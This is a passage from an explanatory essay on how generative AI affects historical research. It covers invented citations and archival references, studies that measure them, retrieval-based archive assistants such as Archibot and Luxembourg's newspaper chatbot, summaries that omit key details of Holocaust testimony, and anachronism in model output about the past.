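Gemini's diary was therefore partly pieced together from real material about the battle, which made it sound authentic. Sand suspects that hallucination is fundamental to the design of generative AI. Asking three chatbots one question can't establish that, as Sand partly acknowledges, and DeepSeek's answer counts against it.

Naser draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger test. Ten models answered 3,030 questions that did not ask for references, and none of the answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that prompts induce models to fabricate citations and that the tendency is not intrinsic to the models. This is useful because a historian can ask for an explanation first and look for the literature elsewhere. But a model can invent evidence without citing anything, and Sand's opening question was only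 about what a diary said.

### Why an archive can't easily prove a record doesn't exist

Librarians can usually settle whether a journal article exists, because journals have tables of contents and large databases index them. Schneider's search was tedious but conclusive, since the issue was on the shelf and the article was not in it.

Archives rarely have a complete list of their holdings. A finding aid may describe a hundred boxes in one line, and some collections have no catalogue, or only a typed list in the reading room. Archivists also renumber series, and files move between institutions, so a correct reference in a 1960s book may match nothing in today's catalogue. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a reference was invented.

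In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) posted an *Important notice* warning that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, published in Scientific American the same month, names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The notice advises people to start from the official catalogue or from published works that cite the archive accurately. It also states that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. That claim is too strong, given DeepSeek's reply to Sand, but it is a reasonable warning to give the public.

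The ICRC also denies withholding records. It says that if staff cannot find a reference, the reference may be incomplete, the document may be in another institution, or a chatbot may have made the reference up. Archives do close some files for privacy or security, so a person who has just read a confident description of a file may take "we can't find it" as a refusal. Gizmodo, commenting on Vergano's article, reported that users seem not to believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist. The librarian in the article did not go that far, so the evidence for widespread suspicion is thin.

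The librarian was Sarah Falls, who is in charge of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia. The library estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and Falls told Vergano that some of these cite published works or unique documents that do not exist. The share with false references must therefore be smaller than 15%. But a single false reference can take a long time to check, and Falls said that staff find it much harder to show that an item does not exist when it is a unique document. The library planned to ask researchers to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and expected to limit the time its staff spend on verification. In a 2026 post, the library reported that such questions were still increasing, although it thought outright falsehoods might be less common than in the early days of chatbots. Both could be true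 if many more people now use chatbots.

A time limit also harms people who never used a chatbot. A genuine but garbled reference, copied from an old footnote, looks much like an invented one, and staff who have come to expect invented references may stop looking sooner.

Other institutions report similar requests. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) describes a growing number in Michigan. *AI for Archival Research?* (2026), from the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, reports a sharp increase in reference questions written with chatbots, but also says that chatbots direct researchers to Hagley collections they might not have found in earlier searches.

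### How many invented citations there are

The largest count so far comes from the sciences and social sciences. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online repositories. They searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove references to non-academic sources and help repair titles that software had extracted badly. Finally, they searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

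Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly steady, and counted only the later excess as invented. If 1% of references failed in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, for example, they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were invented. This method estimates the total but doesn't show which references are false.

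| Repository | Main subjects | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine, published articles | 0.27% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |

An estimated 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. The data stop in August, so this figure assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year. Something other than language models could in principle have caused the rise, but on arXiv the rate of invented citations was higher in subfields and individual papers whose wording suggested more use of AI.

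Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. A biomedical audit reported by *Fortune* (2026) found the same, which the magazine took as a sign that most cases are accidental. A scholar who accepts a list of suggestions and checks only half of it would produce this pattern. SSRN was partly an exception, because the share of its papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by about two percentage points, compared with less than 0.2 elsewhere.

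SSRN is the closest of the four repositories to history, but its papers also cover economics, law and much else, and the audit gives no separate figure for historians. The method would also miss most of what matters in a historian's footnotes, because it looks for titles and a reference to a box in an archive usually has none. GPT-4o-mini would probably have removed an invented shelfmark when it filtered out references that did not look academic. The true rate in history could be higher or lower than 1.91%.

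Peer review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints containing unmatched references through to publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. A historian's referee may have to write to an archive or travel to it to check a manuscript reference, whereas a biology referee can look up a title in seconds.

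Naser tested ten models without web search. Asked for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, they produced 69,557 citations, which Naser's software looked up in three databases. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of invented references, at 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 56.8%. The rates are probably a little too high, because another model searched the web for 75 of the supposedly invented works and found eight. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini invented a much smaller share than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 invented a larger share than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Many of the ten were small, cheap versions, and all are now at least a generation old, so the percentages do not describe the best current systems.

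Every model invented references at a higher rate when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. This fits the account of how models store references, since texts repeat references to older classics more often.

Naser also found a simple filter for invented references: when at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. For historians, the trouble is that this filter is also likely to discard real works that are little known. The real works the models cited were very well known, with a median of between 359 and 1,133 citations each, depending on the model. A good article on one parish in a county journal may have a dozen citations, so three models are unlikely to agree on it.

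### What web search fixes

Chatbots with web search invent references much less often because they can copy them from pages they have found, but they still invent some. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that such systems cite. They followed each link and classed it as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had no copy. Some of these links may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

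Across ten systems from 2025 or earlier, between 3% and 13% of the addresses had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their addresses as a group, compared with 4.8% for chatbots that search once. But the test included only two such agents. Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a smaller share than most of the simpler systems. The difference between the groups therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

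In a second test, three models answered 2,177 questions that experts had written in 32 fields. Theology had the highest rate of dead links, at 11.4%, and Business had the lowest, at 5.4%. Classical Studies was also among the worst. These figures include links to real pages that have since disappeared. Scholarship on the ancient world often depends on small specialist websites, so lost pages may account for some of the dead links.

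Dead links turned out to be easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the models a small program that tests whether a link works, and the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not determine whether between 10% and 20% of the links worked, often because of a paywall or a site that blocks automated visitors. Most of a sample of these links worked in an ordinary browser.

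A working link shows only that a page exists. The page may not support the claim, or it may be a bad source. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026), a historian of Nazi Germany at the University of Leeds, encountered a bad source while using ChatGPT to find out exactly when in 1938 the antisemitic children's book *Der Giftpilz* had appeared. The date matters because historians read the book differently depending on whether it came before or after Germany's annexation of Austria in March and the pogrom in November.

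ChatGPT first attributed the book to its publisher, Julius Streicher, instead of its author, Ernst Hiemer. After Waddington corrected it, the system cited a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which Waddington checked and found to be real. In a later session it answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third session it recommended a web page as scholarship. The link led to the Internet Archive, where Waddington found a neo-Nazi edition of the book with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

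A link checker would have passed that edition and missed the denial, which may be the most damaging of the errors for research. An invented source wastes time only until someone fails to find it, but a historian who is told that a real source does not exist has no reason to look, so the mistake may never come to light. Waddington caught all of these errors through prior knowledge of the subject, which most people who ask such questions lack.

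Waddington does not give the model version or the dates of the sessions, and one historian's experience can't show how common such errors are. Waddington also finds the tools useful. Over two and a half years, they have cut the time needed to build archival databases from months to days and pointed Waddington to unfamiliar Japanese foreign ministry records. The chatbot that made the errors also supplied the genuine Goebbels entry.

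Models sometimes attribute the wrong thing to a real source. Waddington gave Gemini a passage from *Mein Kampf* to analyse, and it attributed the text to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and built a plausible interpretation on that basis. Zhao and colleagues believe that real citations that do not support the claim are more common than invented ones. Their audit could not count citations of this kind, because that would mean reading each cited work and judging what it says. Software is beginning to help with this for online articles, but someone still has to read a letter that exists only on paper in an archive.

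### How inventions enter the published record

Scholars made false references long before chatbots existed, and one case in Korean history shows how hard archival ones are to expose. Retraction Watch (2016) reported that Balazs Szalontai, a historian at Korea University, had accused Charles Armstrong of Columbia University of citing irrelevant or non-existent sources in *Tyranny of the Weak*, a history of North Korea in the Cold War. The book had won a major prize in East Asian history in 2014. One complaint was that the few archive files anyone had located contained only part of what the book attributed to them, or none of it. Armstrong told Retraction Watch that he stood by the book and was correcting errors as he found them, and that the errors did not undermine its main conclusions. Columbia later found that he had plagiarised sources and announced that he would retire (Hotham, *Award-winning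 North Korea scholar plagiarized sources, university finds*).

No language model was involved. The prize committee missed the problem, and it took a specialist who knew the same archives to find it. Models may now make it easy to produce such footnotes by accident, but they do not increase the number of specialists who can check them.

Documented cases of AI-invented references in historical scholarship are still few. One of the closest comes from a humanities journal, *Disability Studies Quarterly*, which retracted an article that falsely cited six scholars, including Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the journal's editor wrote to Richardson that March to apologise and also informed the other scholars. Richardson praised the editor for this. She suspects that most invented citations are never discovered, so the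 small number of known cases in history may reflect how rarely anyone checks citations.

Editing does not reliably catch invented quotations. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a 2026 trade book about AI, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) admits that 26 of its quotations did not hold up. According to Northeastern University (2026), they included quotations attributed to its professor Lisa Feldman Barrett. Historians mostly quote people who have died and so cannot dispute a false quotation, as Barrett could.

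Other books give readers nothing to check. In one week in the autumn of 2025, someone using the name Blake Whiting published 13 archaeology and history books on Amazon, with subjects ranging from the collapse of Bronze Age states around 1177 BCE to a newly found Silk Road city. In The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, the journalist Andrew Lawler concludes that Whiting does not exist and that unknown people produced the books with AI. Lawler has a stake in this, since he believes the books rework his own articles. The evidence is circumstantial but strong. No one could research 13 such books in a week, Whiting has no biography, website or university post, and the scholars Lawler asked had never heard of him.

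Eric Cline, an archaeologist who has written his own book on 1177 BCE, told Lawler that Whiting's book on the subject "reads beautifully and is accurate". The problems here are missing sources and a possibly invented account of research, rather than invented facts about the past. In the introduction to the Silk Road volume, the author describes in the first person coming across news of the discovery while researching trade networks, and being sceptical at first. If Lawler is right, none of that research took place. Cline found no footnotes or bibliography in the book on 1177 BCE, so a reader cannot tell which statements come from excavation reports and which from a magazine. If a later book in the series contained an error, nothing in it would help anyone trace where the error came from.

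Amazon told Lawler that it removes books that break its guidelines, whether or not AI wrote them, and declined to comment on Whiting. It limits each author to ten titles a week. The scale of such publishing is in dispute. FlowingData (2026) summarises a New York Times report on two business school professors who examined about 10 million books on Amazon. The professors found that the number of new e-books had risen from around 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025, and that AI had affected nonfiction the most. Amazon replied that its internal figures showed less growth, but did not release them.

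Invented references can also spread without anyone reading them. The article that Schneider looked for in 2023 had passed from a chatbot to a web post, and then to a researcher who asked a library for it in good faith. If the researcher had cited it without asking, the next reader would have found it in a scholarly footnote. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as citations in other papers. Developers train new models on many of the same papers, so a later model may learn an invented title as though it were real.

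This also affects how invented references are counted. In their audit, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference missing from their main databases if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. The rule is sensible for obscure but real books, but it also means that an invented reference is counted as genuine once enough authors have copied it.

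## Archive assistants that answer historical questions

Archive assistants give a language model real documents and tell it to answer from them, which is one way to stop it from inventing sources. The software keeps a list of the documents it supplied, so its references usually lead to real files, unlike the catalogue numbers that general chatbots make up. But the model receives only a few passages from the collection, so its answer can mislead a historian even if every sentence in it is true.

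### From a question to an answer

Most archive assistants search for relevant text before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Delépine (2025), who heads the European Parliament's archives, explains in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* how the archives' assistant, Archibot, does this. Software cuts each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens, roughly half a page. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects, so passages about milk quotas and dairy surpluses should get similar vectors even if they share few words.

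When a user types a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The system then looks for passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, which it measures by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the vectors had two numbers instead of 1,024, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match, while a passage at (4, −3) would score zero.

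Archibot takes the 20 best results from this comparison and adds the 10 best from a keyword search on names. Another program ranks the 30 again and keeps at most eight, dropping any that score less than 40% of the top score. Anthropic's model Claude receives the remaining results with the question and writes the answer. The developers have set Claude's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero.

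Grounding answers in archival sources should make hallucination rarer, though Delépine goes further and writes that it avoids the problem. The search can still fail before the model writes anything. Cosine similarity measures subject matter, not whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so speeches for and against the same motion may score about equally.

In 2023, the National Library of Luxembourg built an assistant for its digitised newspapers. Maurer (2023), in *chat.eluxemburgensia.lu*, reports a test on 5,000 German and 5,000 French passages about the same topic. Their vectors separated by language, so a question in German would have turned up mainly German articles. The library solved this with translation, and the assistant now searches for articles in both languages whatever language the user writes in.

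Splitting documents into pieces also causes problems. The help page on eluxemburgensia.lu, the library's newspaper site, warns that the assistant sometimes answers from the less relevant part of a long article. In an archival file, the model might receive a minister's proposal but not the note two pages later that withdraws it.

### How much of the evidence reaches the model

Suppose 200 documents in a collection are relevant to a question, and the system passes on 20 passages, each from a different document. At most 10% of the relevant documents can then inform the answer. If five of the passages are irrelevant, the maximum falls to 7.5%. With a limit of eight passages, as in Archibot, the maximum is 4%.

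Those few documents are also chosen for their resemblance to the question, so they aren't a random sample. If a historian asks about "strikes", union minutes that use that word may rank above police reports that call the same events "disturbances", and the answer will then lean towards the union's version. Embedding models can match different words for the same thing, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

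According to the Luxembourg help page, the chatbot can't answer a question that a person could not answer by reading a few articles. For example, it could not list the opening dates of the Schueberfouer, an annual funfair, unless a single article contained them all. Yet the page's advice on wording suggests asking for a price list of houses sold on Boulevard Royal, with addresses. The chatbot would build that list from whichever sales appeared in the articles it retrieved, and a reader would have no way to tell how many it had missed.

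The limit matters even more when the assistant finds nothing. Suppose it reports no debate on asbestos in 1971. Perhaps nobody debated asbestos that year, but the minutes could also be lost, undigitised, or worded in a way that the search failed to match. The assistant gives the same answer in each case, although a historian would draw different conclusions from them.

Historians at the Luxembourg Centre for Contemporary and Digital History (C2DH) tested the library's assistant in a workshop. C2DH's *History's New Chatty Companion* (2024) reports that questions about the Bommeleeër affair, a series of bombings in Luxembourg in the 1980s, produced only limited answers. This was because most of the digitised newspapers date from before the Second World War, and the run of one major daily, the *Luxemburger Wort*, stopped at 1980. Anyone who did not know this could have concluded that the press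 had paid the bombings little attention.

Newer systems, in which a model works as an agent, can read their first results, find that the clerks used a different term, and search again with that term. In September 2026 the Swedish National Archives (Riksarkivet) invited researchers to try a connection that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude search its finding aids and collections, fetch images and read transcribed handwriting. Riksarkivet's *Test our new AI integration* suggests asking who sat on the boards of Swedish companies in the 1910s.

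An agent that searches repeatedly can find many more of the relevant documents. In the example above, ten searches that each returned 20 new documents would cover all 200. If half the results after the first search were repeats, the agent would still see 20 + (9 × 10) = 110 documents, or 55%. But the agent doesn't have the total, so it has to decide when to stop without a measure of how many it has missed. Its results also depend on how archivists described the files and which pages someone has transcribed. If it takes notes, as it may have to on a long task, its final answer comes from the notes.

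Historians, too, rarely know how many relevant documents exist, but they can read a series from beginning to end and say so in a footnote. Readers then know how much weight to give a failure to find something. An assistant that answers from only the eight best-matching passages gives them no such basis for judgment. An agent could read a whole digitised series and report that it had done so, and a log of its searches would be more complete than most scholars' notes.

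### The assistants in use

Archibot opened to the public in October 2024. Its coverage of the archive is hard to establish. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* advertises access to more than 2.1 million documents. In a talk at C2DH, its makers promised thousands of legislative documents from 1952 to 1994. Finn and Khosrowi cite a 2024 report that the assistant drew on 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. The archive held around five million items in total, according to the 2023 annual report of the Archives of the European Parliament.

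Some of these figures may count different things, and the coverage has probably grown, but the differences are large enough to matter. If the assistant searched 75,000 files, its failure to find a document is weak evidence that the document is missing from an archive of five million items.

The Archives of the European Parliament invite users to "chat directly with the Archive's documents" on the Parliament's website. Finn and Khosrowi found that users of the assistant were instructed to ask specific questions about 1952 to 1994, or about debates from 1999 to 2004, but the suggested questions included "What was the Maastricht Treaty?", which an encyclopaedia would answer better. The assistant's answers typically give the main point, then a list of supporting points that refer to documents, then a summary. Some warn that the selected documents may be biased, which Finn and Khosrowi count as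 a strength.

Luxembourg's assistant searches eight million newspaper articles, which its developers split into 9.5 million passages. Maurer reports that creating the vectors for these passages cost only €450, and that each question cost about two cents in October 2023, when the system used GPT-3.5. At these prices, many more archives will probably build one. The National Library of Luxembourg's launch notice, *Eluxemburgensia.lu now has a new chatbot* (2023), described the assistant as experimental. Under every reply, the assistant lists the articles it used.

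The United States National Archives has piloted an assistant called Archie AI. Finn and Khosrowi describe a staff demonstration in which it called itself an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some of the archivists watching. One sample question was how John F. Kennedy's assassination had affected the Cold War, to which historians could give many conflicting answers.

Published evaluations of these systems are limited. In the C2DH workshop, the Luxembourg assistant did well on specific questions about people and events but badly on broad or humorous ones. When asked about Gustave Simon, it gave answers about two men with that name: the Nazi governor of occupied Luxembourg and a singer who taught at the conservatoire. Participants liked that it was cautious and reported when it had found nothing. Ratings from ordinary users add little evidence, because users left 96% of replies unrated and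 split evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down on the rest.

The European Parliament tested Claude on 30 questions in French. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, obtained the results through a request for documents, and its *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) argues from them that the system is unreliable. Its main example is an answer that named "Robert Schuman 7" as a first president, which ICCL thinks may be the address of a Brussels café. However, the article is inconsistent about whether the question concerned the European Commission or the Parliament. Schuman never led the Commission, but he became the first president of the European Parliamentary Assembly in 1958, so his name would be a defensible answer about the Parliament, and the 7 might be a stray reference number.

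ICCL's criticism about the intended users is better supported. The Parliament's documents described the system as designed for researchers, archivists and historians, yet the Parliament opened it to everyone without assessing it for the general public. The documents mention Claude Sonnet 3.0 and 3.5, both from 2024, so the errors are weak evidence about current models.

Anthropic advertises an 80% reduction in time spent searching and analysing documents. A historian would also want to know the recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, to judge how likely it is that the assistant has missed something when it reports finding nothing. To measure recall, someone who knows a series well would have to list every document that bears on a question and check how many the assistant retrieved. Neither the workshop nor the Parliament's 30 questions measured this.

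### Would "instant history" survive a perfect tool?

Finn and Khosrowi argue that archive assistants, besides making errors, blur the distinctions between sources, archives, finding aids and historical accounts on which historical work depends. Suppose a member of parliament claimed in 1965 that farmers supported a new policy. The record of the speech is a source, and good evidence of what the member claimed. The archive is the body of records that parliament had reasons to keep, including this one. A finding aid helps researchers locate the record. A historical account would weigh the speech against farmers' letters, votes and protests to decide whether the claim was true.

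When someone asks an archive assistant whether farmers supported a policy, it locates sources as a finding aid would, quotes from them, and writes a paragraph that reads like a historical account. That paragraph can look like the archive's own conclusion when it appears under the title "Ask the EP Archives". Finn and Khosrowi worry that users will come to expect "instant history", in which asking a question is enough to learn what happened.

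We can see how much of this depends on the faults of current systems by imagining an assistant that makes no factual errors. Everything it reports is in the documents, and every reference is correct.

Finn and Khosrowi start from the premise that people and institutions have shaped every record. That would be true even with a perfect assistant, since a flawless report of the Parliament's files still reports what the Parliament chose to write down. They concede in a footnote that some information, such as dates or who attended a meeting, is more robust. This concession applies to a lot of everyday archival work. Someone who wants to know which members attended a committee in May 1965 needs the attendance list, and an assistant that reads it correctly has answered the question.

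Finn and Khosrowi also argue that the assistants skip most of what historians do between finding a document and writing about it. This is true of a system that runs one search and writes from eight passages, however accurate it is, but less clearly true of an agent that can read a whole series and explain its choices. The objection is therefore to a design that archives could change. They add that historical writing arguably needs empathy and a sense of how a subject relates to the present, which they think no current language model has. A test of accuracy could not settle this second objection, which matters more for a history of the camps than for a list of company directors.

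The evidence that users are misled is weak. Besides the LinkedIn commenter who was enthusiastic about unfiltered history, Finn and Khosrowi quote marketing copy, press coverage and another commenter, who did not trust the assistant naively but feared it would "rewrite history" in the name of safety. A few comments can't show how most users understand the tool. If users are being misled, though, an assistant that made no mistakes would probably make the problem worse, because people often learn to distrust a tool by catching its mistakes.

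Even a perfect assistant would be opaque. Archibot's temperature setting should keep the answers to identical questions nearly constant, but rewording a question changes its vector, which can change the passages the model receives. Two historians who word the same question differently could then get accurate answers that rest on different documents, with no explanation of why the system retrieved one set rather than the other.

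The argument is therefore strongest on selection and on what the output is called. Finn and Khosrowi suggest replacing "answer" with a term such as "document synthesis". The new term would be easy for an archive to adopt and would describe the paragraph more accurately, but the reader would still not know what the other 192 documents contained.

### What a summary leaves out

A model can also drop the most important part of a document it has been given. In the best-known example, Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, had ChatGPT summarise the testimonies of five Holocaust survivors, recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut. Burzlaff published the test in *Rethinking History* in September 2025.

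Holocaust survivor Luisa D. was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories* recounts that when she was in danger of dying of thirst, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on the child's lips to give her moisture. ChatGPT's summary of her account left this out. A historian could use the detail as evidence of how people in hiding tried to keep their children alive, and of what a survivor still remembered 53 years later.

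Other losses were harder to identify. Samuel W. recalled taking 25 lashes in a camp without a groan and being praised for it by a German officer. Burzlaff thought that ChatGPT handled the facts but missed the psychology of a man who could describe this decades later without visible emotion. Jacobo B., who had hidden a ring under his tongue knowing that discovery meant death, moved back and forth in his testimony between Kraków, the forests and the Austrian Alps. ChatGPT sorted such accounts into categories. A thematic summary like this discards the order in which a person remembers things, which can itself be evidence. Burzlaff's students nonetheless praised how efficiently ChatGPT organised testimony under themes such as "childhood in hiding".

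Burzlaff argues in the Scimex press release *AI risks overwriting history* that the omission in Luisa's case is enough to show that human historians remain indispensable, and that a tool which falters on Holocaust testimony will distort subtler histories too. Five testimonies can't support such large conclusions. Neither the press release nor ScienceBlog's article gives the version of ChatGPT, the prompts or the length of the summaries, all of which affect what a summary includes. A 300-word summary of a 15,000-word testimony, for example, has to leave out 98% of the words, whoever writes it. A second attempt, or a request for the most unusual moments, might have kept the mother's act.

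A stronger test would have historians mark the details that matter before anyone writes a summary. Several models and several people would then summarise each testimony more than once, always to the same length. That would show how often models lose these details and whether they lose more than people do. Findings about the Holocaust need separate testing on other subjects, because a summary of a land dispute may go wrong in different ways.

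Burzlaff's example does show that a smooth and apparently complete summary can lack what a historian would most want to know. There is also some evidence that some kinds of detail are more likely to be lost than others. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), a research group led by Todd Presner at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that when models wrote about the Holocaust from their training, their accounts were often accurate on well-documented events. But the models left out important information unpredictably, avoided politically charged words, and tended to turn atrocities into stories of resilience with a moral. If they do the same when they summarise documents, details like Luisa's are the most likely to disappear.

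Presner's group now has a grant to follow several models over time, and UCLA's *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant* describes a plan to test whether retrieval from authoritative sources improves their answers. Retrieval may well correct factual errors, but Burzlaff's test gives some reason to doubt that it will prevent omissions, since ChatGPT left material out even though it already had the authoritative source.

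Refusing to use computers on testimony also has a drawback, because nobody can listen to all of it. In the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Listening to Holocaust Testimonies in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Renana Keydar, who works on computational analysis of testimonies at the Hebrew University, describes an approach called "distant listening". The approach is meant to cover tens of thousands of testimonies while preserving the flow of each as a conversation between two people.

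What the software searches strongly affects which recordings a historian chooses to play. If it searches summaries, it will never lead a historian who wants to know what mothers did in hiding to Luisa's recording. If it searches passages of the full transcript, it has a good chance of finding her, even if the passage contains none of the words in the question.

### Assistants as finding aids

Finn and Khosrowi themselves see significant potential in this kind of search, which can bring together documents that share a theme but no keyword or catalogue tag. It also works across languages. Delépine gives the example of someone asking in Maltese about a 1965 debate that survives only in another language, where a keyword search in Maltese would find nothing.

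In the spring of 2026, Smithsonian Institution researchers began using AI models other than chatbots to connect objects from the American Revolution with records in other catalogues and institutions. Sloan (2026) reports in *How the Smithsonian is using AI to connect artifacts from the American Revolution* that they found a silversmith's newspaper advertisement from around 1774 for a creamer similar to one in the Smithsonian's collection. Finding the advertisement by hand would have meant searching several catalogues. A curator can check the match in a few minutes by comparing the advertisement with the creamer, so a poor match wastes little time.

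In *If the Sources Could Talk*, Gonzalez Garcia and Weilbach (2023) loaded 86 books on migration, slavery, Cuba and related subjects into a retrieval system and asked language models 40 questions of the sort that undergraduates face. Gonzalez Garcia, a historian of Irish migration, had chosen books she knew well. The models answered with no passages from the books, with four and with eight, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong. They could not connect the ChatGPT website to the books, so it answered without them. The ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 results date from July 2023.

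| Model | No passages | Four passages | Eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 57.5% | 50% | 60% |
| XGen | 75% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Beluga | 77.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 75% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT website | 92.5% | not tested | not tested |

Retrieval helped only slightly and inconsistently. Each question was worth 2.5 points, so Falcon's gain with eight passages amounted to a single question. Its score on questions of fact fell from 60% to 20%. ChatGPT got the best result, without access to any of the books. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are now only of historical interest.

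Two features of the design still matter for anyone testing an assistant today. The test used only questions whose answers were known to be in the books, so it could not show how the systems behaved when the evidence was missing. It also marked whole answers right or wrong, which can hide false statements. Asked where in Ireland Protestants lived, XGen replied that they were in all parts of the country but concentrated in towns and in "the southern province". This answer was marked correct, although Irish Protestants have been concentrated in the north.

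The paper's most durable idea was to return the retrieved passages with the answer, so that a researcher could check the answer against them. Anyone who did that with XGen's reply might have caught the mistake. But checking passages can't reveal documents the search missed, and older tools remain useful for finding those. On its help page, the Luxembourg library directs users who need every reference to a person or place back to the keyword search.

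## Anachronism in what models say about the past

A model can describe the past in present-day terms even when it transcribes a page correctly and cites only real documents. Historians make the same mistake and spend years learning to avoid it. Language models are prone to it because developers train them mostly on recent text, which usually makes present-day facts, wording and assumptions the most likely output.

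### Four kinds of anachronism

The simplest kind of anachronism is an impossible fact, which puts something in a period before it existed. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. In one question, the model must give the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. Ferrite antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the right response is that the handbook's author could not have known. But training text contains much more about the antenna's compact size than about the time before it existed, so a model may give that size as the answer.

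Anachronistic style is harder to spot. In an 1888 medical textbook, the beat of the heart's ventricle is "the real cause" of blood flow, while in a modern model's output, the heart's contraction and relaxation are the "primary driver". Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960. It also changes the meaning, because "the real cause" implies that there is only one and "primary driver" does not. Models are trained mostly on recent text, which makes them more likely to produce the modern phrase, much as it makes modern spelling more likely in a transcription.

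Models can also attribute modern assumptions to people in the past. A writer in 1913 described sunrise on the Moon as richly coloured, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. Most of what a model has learned about the Moon comes from people who had seen such photographs. If it describes a black sky and hard shadows while writing as an author of 1913, it mentions no object that didn't exist then and may use no modern phrases, but it gives that author a picture of the Moon that comes from later photographs.

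Finally, a model can apply modern expectations when it classifies an old document. Suppose a historian gives it a chronicle entry from 1620 and asks it to rate the month's warmth from −3 to +3. The rating depends on what counts as a normal month, and most descriptions of weather in the model's training text are recent, so it may use a modern baseline. The historian could easily miss this, because a number contains no anachronistic wording.

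Models are good at spotting anachronisms when asked to. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 whether US presidents could have done certain things in office, such as flying in an aeroplane. It was right between 91% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the mix of questions. One answer that the study lists as an error looks correct. The model said Ulysses S. Grant could not have used the White House telephone, and according to the study, the White House had no telephone until 1879, two years after Grant left office. The model's real errors included accepting that Barack Obama could have used generative AI as president.

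GPT-4.1 did worse when it had to compare several lifetimes. It scored as low as 62% on one set of questions about whether four presidents had all been alive at the same time. The researchers did not give this test to newer models, but GPT-5 made no mistakes in their tests of putting presidents in order once they allowed it a medium amount of reasoning. A writer's tone and assumptions are much harder to check than dates, which a model can look up or work out.

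### Prompting and fine-tuning in 2025

The simplest way to get period writing from a modern model is to give it a passage from the period and ask it to continue. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year of each book, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate program, trained on dated American texts from 1810 to 2009, then estimated when each continuation had been written.

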